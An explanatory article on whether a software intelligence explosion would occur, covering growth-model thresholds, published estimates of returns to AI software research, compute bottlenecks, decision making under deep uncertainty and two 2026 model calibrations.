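# Acting on AI forecasting models whose conclusions flip at a threshold

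## What a threshold in a model is, and why it makes decisions hard

A threshold value, or knife edge, is a parameter value at which a mathematical model's long-run behaviour changes in kind. In a simple epidemic model, the disease spreads if each case infects more than one other person on average, and dies out if each infects fewer. The threshold value is one, and the model's two regimes are spreading and dying out. Economists use "knife edge" in the same sense for growth models in which steady growth requires a parameter to take one exact value.

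Forecasts of AI progress contain thresholds because AI has begun to do some of the work of improving AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and he called the runaway improvement that might follow an "intelligence explosion". Forecasters now argue mostly about a narrower version, the software intelligence explosion, which is self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Software gets the attention partly because improvements to it can speed up research sooner. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put a better AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually need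 years of manufacturing and construction.

In the standard models, such an explosion depends on whether a single number is above or below 1, and published estimates fall on both sides. A government that consults these models can therefore get a forecast of either runaway growth or gradual slowing from the same equation, depending on the estimate used.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for the level of AI software. As a first approximation, A doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of the same system. The simplest model of a feedback loop makes the rate of improvement equal to k times A to the power p:

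dA/dt = k × A^p

The constant k sets the pace. The growth exponent p sets the regime.

At p = 1 every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. Below 1 each doubling takes longer than the one before. Growth never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling: at p = ½, for instance, A grows roughly as the square of time. Above 1 each doubling is shorter than the last, and the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Starting from a level A₀, the model passes every finite value of A before the date

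t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k × (p − 1))

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives the same expression as an upper bound on the date of blow-up when improvement is at least this fast and p exceeds 1. It rules out blow-up when p is 1 or less and the coefficient stays bounded. A table of growth rates in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows how sharp the division is. When p is 0.999, A grows like time to the power of 1,000, which is enormous but finite at every date, whereas when p is 1.001, A reaches infinity on a particular day.

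Almost nobody expects A to become infinite. Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, since people or machines must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Ord adds an objection based on generation time, the time one trip round the feedback loop takes. If that time can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many trips fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite. But A can still grow faster than any exponential. Even without the infinity, p = 1 separates progress that speeds up from progress that slows down, which is a large difference.

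### Where the exponent comes from

Nobody can yet observe p directly, because no company has handed all of its AI research to AI. Forecasters derive it from a semi-endogenous growth model, a kind of model in which research produces ideas but ideas get harder to find, so that steady growth needs ever more research effort. The economist Charles Jones proposed the usual form in 1995, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

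(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

The left side is the percentage growth rate of software, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The parameter λ captures duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress at λ = 1 but raises it by only about 41 per cent at λ = ½, because researchers repeat each other's work or wait for one another. β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of the software halves the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve.

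The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to software research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. This is because, when effort grows steadily, software growth settles at the pace where difficulty (A^β) rises as fast as input (E^λ).

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

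dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

The growth exponent is therefore p = 1 + λ − β. Since β = λ/r, the same thing in terms of r is

p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r)

At r = 1 the bracket is zero, so p is exactly 1 whatever the value of λ. This means r and p cross 1 together, and λ affects only how far p moves from 1. For example, when r = 1.2, p is 1.17 if λ is 1 and 1.08 if λ is ½.

The weak step is the claim that effort is proportional to A. It holds if all progress consists of running the same system more cheaply. Chan and colleagues also assume it when progress produces more capable systems, but they call this potentially questionable, since even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, the feedback would be stronger than the equation implies. Their version also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, which would make the feedback weaker. *Efficiency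 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two kinds of progress separately. In that model, research capacity eventually grows at the slower of two rates, one set by the growth of effective computing power and the other by the shrinking share of tasks that only humans can do. The relevant returns are those for the slower rate. The threshold is still one, with growth accelerating above it, continuing at a constant rate at it and slowing below it.

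### Ten doublings on either side of one

Under the equation, each doubling of software takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use this rule for their simulations. The summed doubling times below, with λ = 1 and the length of the first doubling as the unit of time, show how different the regimes would look to someone living through them.

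| r | p | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 30 doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 24.6 | 951 | infinite |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 11.8 | 53.5 | infinite |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 30 | infinite |
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 8.7 | 19.4 | 30.8 |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 9.2 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. They take 11.8 units at r = 0.95, 10 at r = 1 and 8.7 at r = 1.05, so the total falls smoothly across the threshold, by about a quarter. Only the last column has a jump. Results change gradually with r over any finite range and flip abruptly only in the limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* states that each extra per cent of cumulative research changes the growth rate by r − 1 per cent, so the growth rate rises by 0.05 per cent at r = 1.05 and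 falls by the same amount at r = 0.95.

Software efficiency can't improve forever. Davidson and Houlden guess that once AI can fully automate AI research, efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which is 20 to 53 doublings. They also assume that r falls by a constant amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. An r that starts just above the threshold of 1 may therefore not stay there long. With thirty doublings of room, an r that starts at 1.2 falls to 1 after five doublings, and an r that starts at 1.05 falls below 1 before the second doubling is complete. Davidson and Houlden say that the straight-line decline is a very specific assumption that could be too aggressive or too conservative, and there is little evidence for choosing a better one.

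Adding chance to the model makes the timing more uncertain without moving the threshold. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced smooth progress with separate improvements arriving at random times. In their model, as before, an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible if r is 1 or less, but it can take a very long time to arrive. They fitted a probability distribution to one published 90 per cent interval for r, from 0.727 to 2.094, and got a 74 per cent chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the smooth equation gives a median wait of about 17 months and a 7 per cent chance of waiting more than ten years. The average wait is infinite because values of r barely above 1 produce such long delays. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts, but the figures show that an explosion can be certain in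 a model and still be more than a decade away.

### Terms for deciding without knowing

Decision theorists use the term "risk" for situations where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, or at least agreed on. A car insurer cannot tell which customers will crash this year, but it knows from past claims roughly how many will and sets its premiums accordingly.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the values at stake. A couple considering a house by a river could face all three problems. Their two surveyors disagree about whether the new embankment will hold back a flood or trap the water behind it, neither will estimate the odds of a flood, and the couple disagree about what the view is worth. Arguments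 about AI progress are closer to the couple's position than to the insurer's. Before they get to the value of any number in the model, researchers disagree about whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stall the feedback loop, which is a disagreement about the model itself.

A robust strategy does acceptably well across many plausible models and parameter values, though it may be best in none. A traveller who packs several thin layers for a mountain holiday will be a little overdressed on a hot day and a little cold in snow, but can cope with both. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes how to find such strategies by computer. The analyst tests each candidate plan against a very large number of possible futures and looks for the ones in which it fails. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* frames the question as what distinguishes the futures where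 a plan succeeds from those where it fails. Analysts can answer that question without knowing which future is likely.

Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice for the same state of the world. Suppose carrying an umbrella is one unit of bother and getting soaked is ten. Someone who carries the umbrella on a dry day has a regret of 1. Someone who leaves it at home on a wet day has a regret of 9, because carrying it would still have been one unit of bother. On average, carrying it is better whenever the chance of rain is above one in ten.

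The value of information is the expected gain from learning a quantity before deciding. Information has value only if some possible answer would change the decision. A driver with two routes to the airport might save twenty minutes by checking the traffic first. But if the driver already knows that one road is closed, the traffic report is worth nothing, however accurate it is, because the driver will take the other road anyway.

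### Two questions to ask near a threshold

An estimate's distance from the threshold means little unless it is compared with the error in the estimate. An r of 1.2, give or take 0.05, is safely above one, but if r could be anything from 0.4 to 3.6, the range Davidson and Houlden use, the true value could be on either side of one.

Better measurement helps less than one might hope. Ord stresses that these models are extremely sensitive near the threshold, while measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy. He also argues that returns measured over a limited stretch cannot settle whether growth will eventually blow up, because the relationship may change later. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to tell accelerating growth from steady growth. For small accelerations, the number is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ is the proportional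 rise in the pace of improvements after each one. If λ = 1, r = 1.05 and every improvement doubles the software, their formula gives roughly thirty doublings for a 5 per cent error rate. If each improvement is 1 per cent, it gives about 525 improvements, or seven to eight doublings. This observer sees every improvement and already knows the starting pace and how strong any acceleration would be, whereas a regulator has to rely on papers, product releases and whatever the companies choose to disclose.

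The table gives some reason to doubt that the best decision depends on which side of the threshold r falls, though people tend to assume it does. Imagine a safeguard that takes eight units of time to build and has to be ready by the tenth doubling. Work that starts now finishes in time at r = 0.95, 1 and 1.05, and comes too late only if r is above about 1.08. The choice between this safeguard and a cruder one that takes half as long therefore depends on which side of 1.08 r falls, and proving that r is slightly greater than 1 would not affect it. The decision has a different critical value from the model, set by lead times and costs. Similarly, if an umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above one in ten, two forecasters who put the chance at 30 and 60 per cent should both take one, despite their large disagreement about the weather.

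## Returns to software research: estimates on both sides of one

Every published estimate of r is the rate at which software improved over some period divided by the rate at which the research effort behind it grew. Researchers usually measure software improvement by the computing power, or compute, needed to reach a fixed level of performance, such as a given score on an image-recognition test. If the compute needed halves, software has doubled. They measure research effort by counting people, papers, tests or money. For example, if software doubles every 9 months and the research community doubles every 12.6 months, r is 1.4.

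The best data come from computer chess. In 2024 Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, of the research organisation Epoch AI, studied Stockfish, a free chess program with unusually complete public records. Its developers estimate how much each adopted change raises its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. The researchers converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have raised the rating by the same amount. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is a little over one standard error away, so if the errors are roughly normal, there is about a 13 per cent chance that r in chess exceeds it.

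The researchers had much less data on four other kinds of software: image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming, and SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. For each, they measured output by a single average growth rate and input by the number of people publishing on the subject. All four median estimates were above 1, but none significantly, and the researchers gave more weight to chess. They also warn that 1 isn't always the relevant threshold in these fields. For instance, the image-recognition figure measures the cost of training a system, whereas the feedback loop in the simple model depends on the cost of running one.

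### Five adjustments to one estimate

Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that returns of this size could let progress accelerate once AI did all the research. Davidson and Houlden built on that work. They started with an r of about 1.4, estimated from past image recognition research, and adjusted it five times so that it would apply to future AI research on a fixed stock of chips.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
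|---|---|---|
| None | Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 |
| × 2 | Better training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Developers also improve systems after the main training run | 4 |
| × ¾ | Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Researchers would no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

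They then allowed for a factor of three either way, giving a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and spread the probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale. About 58 per cent of the probability lies above 1, so they put the chance that progress accelerates at roughly 60 per cent.

Davidson and Houlden are open about how much of this is guesswork, and small changes to the guesses are enough to move the median to the threshold. For example, the factor of 2 in the first adjustment is their estimate of how many doublings of the AI workforce would be as useful as training a system with twice the effective compute. They chose 2 because small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. With 1.7, the same chain of adjustments ends at 1.02.

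They also estimated r without any gain in capability, counting only improvements that make existing systems cheaper to run, and got a value between 1 and 2. But that estimate leaves out the three downward adjustments in the table, which lower the range to about 0.3 to 0.6. The case for an r above 1 therefore depends heavily on the claim that making AI researchers smarter is worth as much as adding a great many more of them. That may well be true, but it's much harder to measure than running costs.

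The final adjustment is based on most fields having lower returns than software. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.32 for the whole American economy. Davidson and Houlden assume that returns to AI software research will fall towards the average across fields as the easier improvements run out.

### Language models, by papers and by payroll

In 2025 Anson Ho and the economist Parker Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways. They first used the number of published papers as the input, much as the earlier work did, and got 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates extend below 1.

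Ho and Whitfill then looked at OpenAI's resources from late 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, and assumed that software efficiency tripled each year. The continuous growth rates are then 1.1 for efficiency and about 1.15 for the combined input, so r, the ratio of the two, is about 0.96. Measuring research input by the company's resources instead of by papers halves the estimate, moving it from above one to below one.

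Both measures of research input are incomplete. A count of papers on language omits the work in other fields that language-model researchers borrow from, and a count of OpenAI's resources omits what the company learned from universities and competitors. Academic research probably grows more slowly than the companies do, and if so, a complete count would give slower input growth and a higher r.

### How fast software has improved

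The output is even less certain. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho found that published estimates of progress, including their error ranges, ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. If the inputs in the OpenAI calculation stay the same, r is 0.6 for twofold progress, 2.0 for tenfold and 3.4 for fiftyfold. This uncertainty alone is enough to produce almost all of Davidson and Houlden's range. Ho adds that progress may have been slower before the recent growth of post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run.

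Software progress is hard to measure partly because companies often don't publish how much compute they use, and there is too little public information on post-training compute to establish a trend. Some researchers fit a line to the training compute of similarly scoring systems over time, often with only a handful of points. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 240 million times in a year, which is implausible. Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once, but Ho's version assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argued that, because of this error, true growth could be as much as nine times slower than the model's estimate.

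Much of the progress these studies attribute to better algorithms may come from better data. For example, developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Efficiency estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so they show a gain of more than thirtyfold. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but it doesn't by itself improve the best systems, which an intelligence explosion would have to do.

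Other gains appear only at large scale. Ho discusses experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations and including later improvements gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data. The exact figure is very uncertain because the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment.

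If the pattern holds, though, it matters a great deal for r. A company whose training runs keep growing gets larger and larger gains from ideas it already has, and those gains are counted in the statistics as the work of its researchers. The gains would stop if the company had a fixed stock of chips. Ho says that existing models of an explosion don't explicitly account for this, although Davidson and Houlden's adjustment of 9/16 removes at least some of the effect. Weighing this dependence on scale, which lowers r, against faster measured progress, which raises it, Ho finds an explosion less likely than before, but still gives roughly a 15 per cent chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

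### Whether a speed-up is evidence of an explosion

Some sceptics, including the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, think recent progress already counts against an intelligence explosion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that there is no sign of runaway acceleration.

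Believers in an explosion can accept the first two points, because their own equation has a term for ideas getting harder to find. The dispute is over whether AI adds research effort faster than that difficulty rises. Some newer evidence goes against the third point. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

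Even if METR is right, a doubled pace doesn't show that r exceeds 1. AI assistance adds research effort, which speeds up progress whatever the value of r. r determines whether the pace keeps rising afterwards. Davidson and Houlden treat these two effects separately. They guess that full automation of AI research would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, and that r would determine how the pace changes after that.

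They estimate that software has recently doubled every three months, a pace at which ten doublings take 30 months. After an eightfold speed-up, with their median allowance for duplicated effort and no decline in r, ten doublings take about 4.8 months if r is 0.8 and 3.2 months if r is 1.2. A regulator who needs a year to respond would be too late in both cases, so the date of automation matters much more to that regulator than whether r is above or below one.

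Several writers take positions in between. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects a year or more of rapid progress at the leading companies and accepts that self-improvement is real, but argues that it won't lead to a fast takeoff. The blogger Noah Smith (2026), who published Naam's article, writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that he has come to doubt that the safety debate should be about an explosion at all.

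### When extra researchers run out of chips

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and they could run short of it if the stock of chips is fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several other possible bottlenecks, including human labour, training data and the compute for running AI systems, but compute for experiments has its own threshold, and there have been some attempts to measure this bottleneck.

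The relevant quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often use a production function in which σ is the same whatever the mix of inputs. Let K be research compute, L research labour and γ the weight on compute. Research effort F is then

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 this formula breaks down, and its limit is F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

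If K is fixed and σ is above 1, the power on L is positive, so effort grows without limit as L does. If σ is below 1, the power is negative, so as L grows, the labour term shrinks towards zero and effort approaches a ceiling that depends on K. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, σ is about 0.83 and the ceiling is 32 times the starting level. The figures below extend that example to other values of σ, with equal weights on compute and labour and a starting level of 1.

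| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 330 | none |

As with r, the change at 1 is abrupt only in the limit. With σ at 0.9, a thousandfold increase in labour still raises research effort 17-fold, about half the increase at σ = 1. With σ at 0.5, it only doubles research effort. Judging whether AI progress could become ten times faster for a while therefore requires knowing how far σ is below 1, not just that it is below 1.

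For growth that keeps accelerating, the side does matter. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive a separate condition for each case:

- If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ equals 1, r × (1 − γ) has to exceed 1. The larger the role of compute, the higher r must be.
- If σ is below 1, ideas have to get easier to find as software improves.

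The last condition explains how a shortage of compute can stop the loop even when r exceeds 1. Once effort reaches its ceiling, adding AI researchers achieves almost nothing. Each improvement still makes the next harder to find, so the growth rate falls. It could keep rising only if ideas got easier to find, and then a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

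In the middle case, Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute divides their estimates by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42, and the one from OpenAI's resources from 0.96 to 0.32. All three are now below the threshold of one, but even the lowest would need to be only about three times higher to reach it, compared with Naam's five to ten.

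Davidson and Houlden also assume that σ equals 1, yet they reduced r by only a quarter to allow for fixed compute. They argue that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. Companies have far more compute than they used to, but leading models have grown too, so the number of these experiments a company can run hasn't increased. Past progress therefore can't have depended on running more of them. If Davidson and Houlden had divided r by three instead, their median would be 0.53 rather than 1.2, so this judgement alone determines whether it is above or below one.

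A little direct evidence supports the smaller reduction. AI researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* forecast thought they would make progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute, whereas a two-thirds weight on compute implies a slowdown of 60 to 80 per cent, depending on how much effort researchers duplicate. But the interviewees were guessing about a situation they hadn't been in.

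### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that when wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more of it per employee. If a 1 per cent change in relative prices goes with a 2 per cent change in compute per employee, σ is 2.

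The baseline specification uses labour and raw compute as inputs. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. The estimated σ is therefore high, at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

The second specification replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which Whitfill and Wu calculate by dividing a company's research compute by its training compute. As models grew, the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, so they probably couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers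 achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu also calculated larger standard errors, 0.66 and 0.42, to allow for the guesswork in their data. Even with these, both estimates are more than two standard errors from 1, on opposite sides. Either specification, taken alone, would let a reader reject the other's conclusion with some confidence. The standard errors don't measure the main uncertainty, which is over which model is right.

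A flaw in the data particularly affects the second estimate. Whitfill and Wu had one press report of the ratio between OpenAI's research and training compute, which put it at one to three in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so once the regression controls for training compute, only headcount can still vary in the compute-to-staff ratio. A σ near zero then shows little more than that headcount didn't follow relative prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. They consider the data for the baseline better, but note that if the baseline were the right model, controlling for training compute shouldn't have changed the answer. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and they filled in some wages from job advertisements and similar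 sources.

Even a σ of zero wouldn't by itself stop the loop if better software let the same chips run more experiments. If an improvement doubled both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments the chips could run, research effort would double at any σ, and r alone would again determine the outcome. Whitfill and Wu's second specification excludes this possibility because it measures experiments relative to the leading model. Better algorithms raise the effective size of the leading model and of the experiments in equal proportion, so the company can run no more experiments than before. It could avoid this limit for a time by holding its best model's abilities constant and reducing the compute that model needs. The strength of the bottleneck therefore depends partly on how a company uses its improvements.

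### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data and would now learn more from experiments. They suggest varying training data and algorithms separately to measure how much each contributes to progress. They also suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they invent, and testing whether methods that succeed in small training runs also succeed in large ones. If small runs reliably predict the results of large ones, a company can skip many of its expensive experiments.

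The random budgets test σ most directly. If σ equals 1, each halving of compute slows progress by the same proportion. If σ is below 1, each halving slows progress by a larger proportion than the one before, and if σ is above 1, by a smaller one. At least three budget levels are needed to distinguish these cases, because two would give only an average slowdown per halving. A trial that cut compute to a tenth could at least test the researchers' guess of a 40 per cent slowdown against the 60 to 80 per cent that a two-thirds weight implies.

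No affordable trial would cover the whole range that matters. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as a 900-fold increase in research labour, so the compute available per unit of labour would fall by far more than a factor of ten, and σ might change as it fell. Ho and Whitfill concede that checking an innovation at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, and few organisations have that much. Meanwhile, forecasters have to fit their models to the progress they can observe. Tadepalli and Cunningham did this in 2026, and one of their calibrations came out at the threshold and the other below it.

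## Two calibrations from 2026: one at the threshold, one below it

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists published their calibration in September 2026 and concluded that AI progress wasn't yet feeding on itself strongly enough to keep accelerating. A month later, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI published one that came out almost exactly at that threshold. Their estimates of the returns to research are close, at 1 for Cunningham and colleagues and 1.07 for Tadepalli, but they differ over what AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of AI as companies have used it so far, while Tadepalli calculates its long-run effect as AI takes over more research tasks. The feedback loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself in 2026 and still become strong enough later.

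### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks, which avoids assuming that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Compute here means the chips that run AI systems, not the chips that train them. An improvement on a task AI could already do counts as efficiency.

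The tasks complement each other, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. The table shows results from Tadepalli's formula for a company whose human researchers would produce 1 unit of research by themselves. The calculations use his central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour, as a multiple of human staff | Research output |
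|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 11 |
| 99% | 10 | 11 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 207 |

When AI can do half the tasks, making it a hundred times cheaper to run raises output only from 4.3 to 5.8. People still have to do the other half, so even unlimited compute couldn't lift output above 5.9. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving part of a process comes to limit the whole. The gains from extra capability, by contrast, are limited by total labour. If AI labour is ten times the human staff, the company has eleven staffs' worth of labour in total, and raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent only spreads the same labour over more tasks.

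An explosion therefore requires both efficiency returns and capability returns to exceed 1. The efficiency returns are r, applied to the efficiency of running AI. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks (5.9 in the example) doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The smaller of the two returns determines how fast progress eventually speeds up or slows down.

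### Six inputs

Tadepalli estimates both returns from six numbers.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency progress | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5- to 7.5-fold |
| Growth of research effort | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9- to 3.2-fold |
| Time for AI's time horizon to double | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| Tail index of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
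| Elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

Calculating the efficiency returns takes only the top two rows. In continuous growth rates, efficiency rises by 0.92 a year and research effort by 0.86, so their ratio is 1.07.

Capability is harder because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. The tail index k describes how quickly long tasks become rare. At 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. Writing s for the software share, g_h for the growth rate of the horizon and g_R for that of research effort, the capability returns are

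r_C = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

With unrounded inputs this gives 3.45, well above 1, although some of the inputs are poorly supported. The estimate of k comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and Tadepalli says that no direct estimate of σ exists. Setting either k to the bottom of its range or σ to zero lowers the capability returns to about 1.4, and doing both lowers them to about 0.5.

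The efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold, and their main input is an average of four estimates that disagree. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Net of cheaper hardware, that cost falls about 3.2-fold a year. The other three estimates concern training and get a sixth of the weight each. Dividing each by the same growth in research effort shows what it would imply alone:

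| Estimate | Progress a year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running language models | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

Leaving out the lowest estimate would raise the average returns from 1.07 to 1.26. Arguably it should get more weight instead, since gains that depend on scale would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. But the estimate measures the cost of training, whereas Tadepalli's model depends on the cost of running AI. The choice of weights is a judgement, and it can determine the model's conclusion.

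### Why 49 per cent is not a probability

To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from distributions over these ranges and calculated both returns each time.

| | Central estimate | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
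| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

In 49 per cent of draws, both returns exceed 1. In another 37 per cent, only the capability returns do, so slow efficiency progress prevents the explosion. The median capability returns are well below the central estimate because the ranges for k and σ both lie mostly below their central values.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. It is the share of draws from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, so it depends on that choice. For instance, leaving out the lowest of the four efficiency estimates would raise the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56 to roughly 70 per cent without any new evidence. Tadepalli adds that even someone who took the model literally couldn't get a precise probability from it, because the data are noisy and describe past rather than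 present AI development.

The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust. The efficiency returns are the smaller of the two in 80 per cent of draws, and this comparison doesn't depend on whether either is above or below 1. Research effort appears in the denominator of both, so an error in measuring it cancels out.

### What learning one number would settle

Tadepalli also calculated which of the six inputs most affects whether the model predicts an explosion. The method, variance-based sensitivity analysis, starts from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), where p is the share of draws that explode. This variance is greatest when p is 50 per cent and zero when the outcome is certain. For each input, the analyst calculates how much the variance would fall, on average, if that input were known exactly and the others stayed uncertain.

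Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none explode, while among the fastest fifth 85 per cent do. Someone who started at 50 per cent would still be, on average, about as uncertain as a forecaster who gives one outcome a five-in-six chance.

The growth of research effort accounts for 11 per cent of the variance by itself, and none of the other inputs accounts for more than 2 per cent. Learning all five of them together would remove 24 per cent. The remaining 31 per cent comes from combinations. For example, fast efficiency progress doesn't produce an explosion if the capability returns are too low.

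Like the 49 per cent, these percentages describe uncertainty only within one model, given the chosen ranges. An input the model omits scores zero, however much it matters in reality. Tadepalli concludes that better measurement of efficiency progress has the highest value of information, but the calculation concerns whether an explosion occurs, not whether knowing the answer would change a government's decision.

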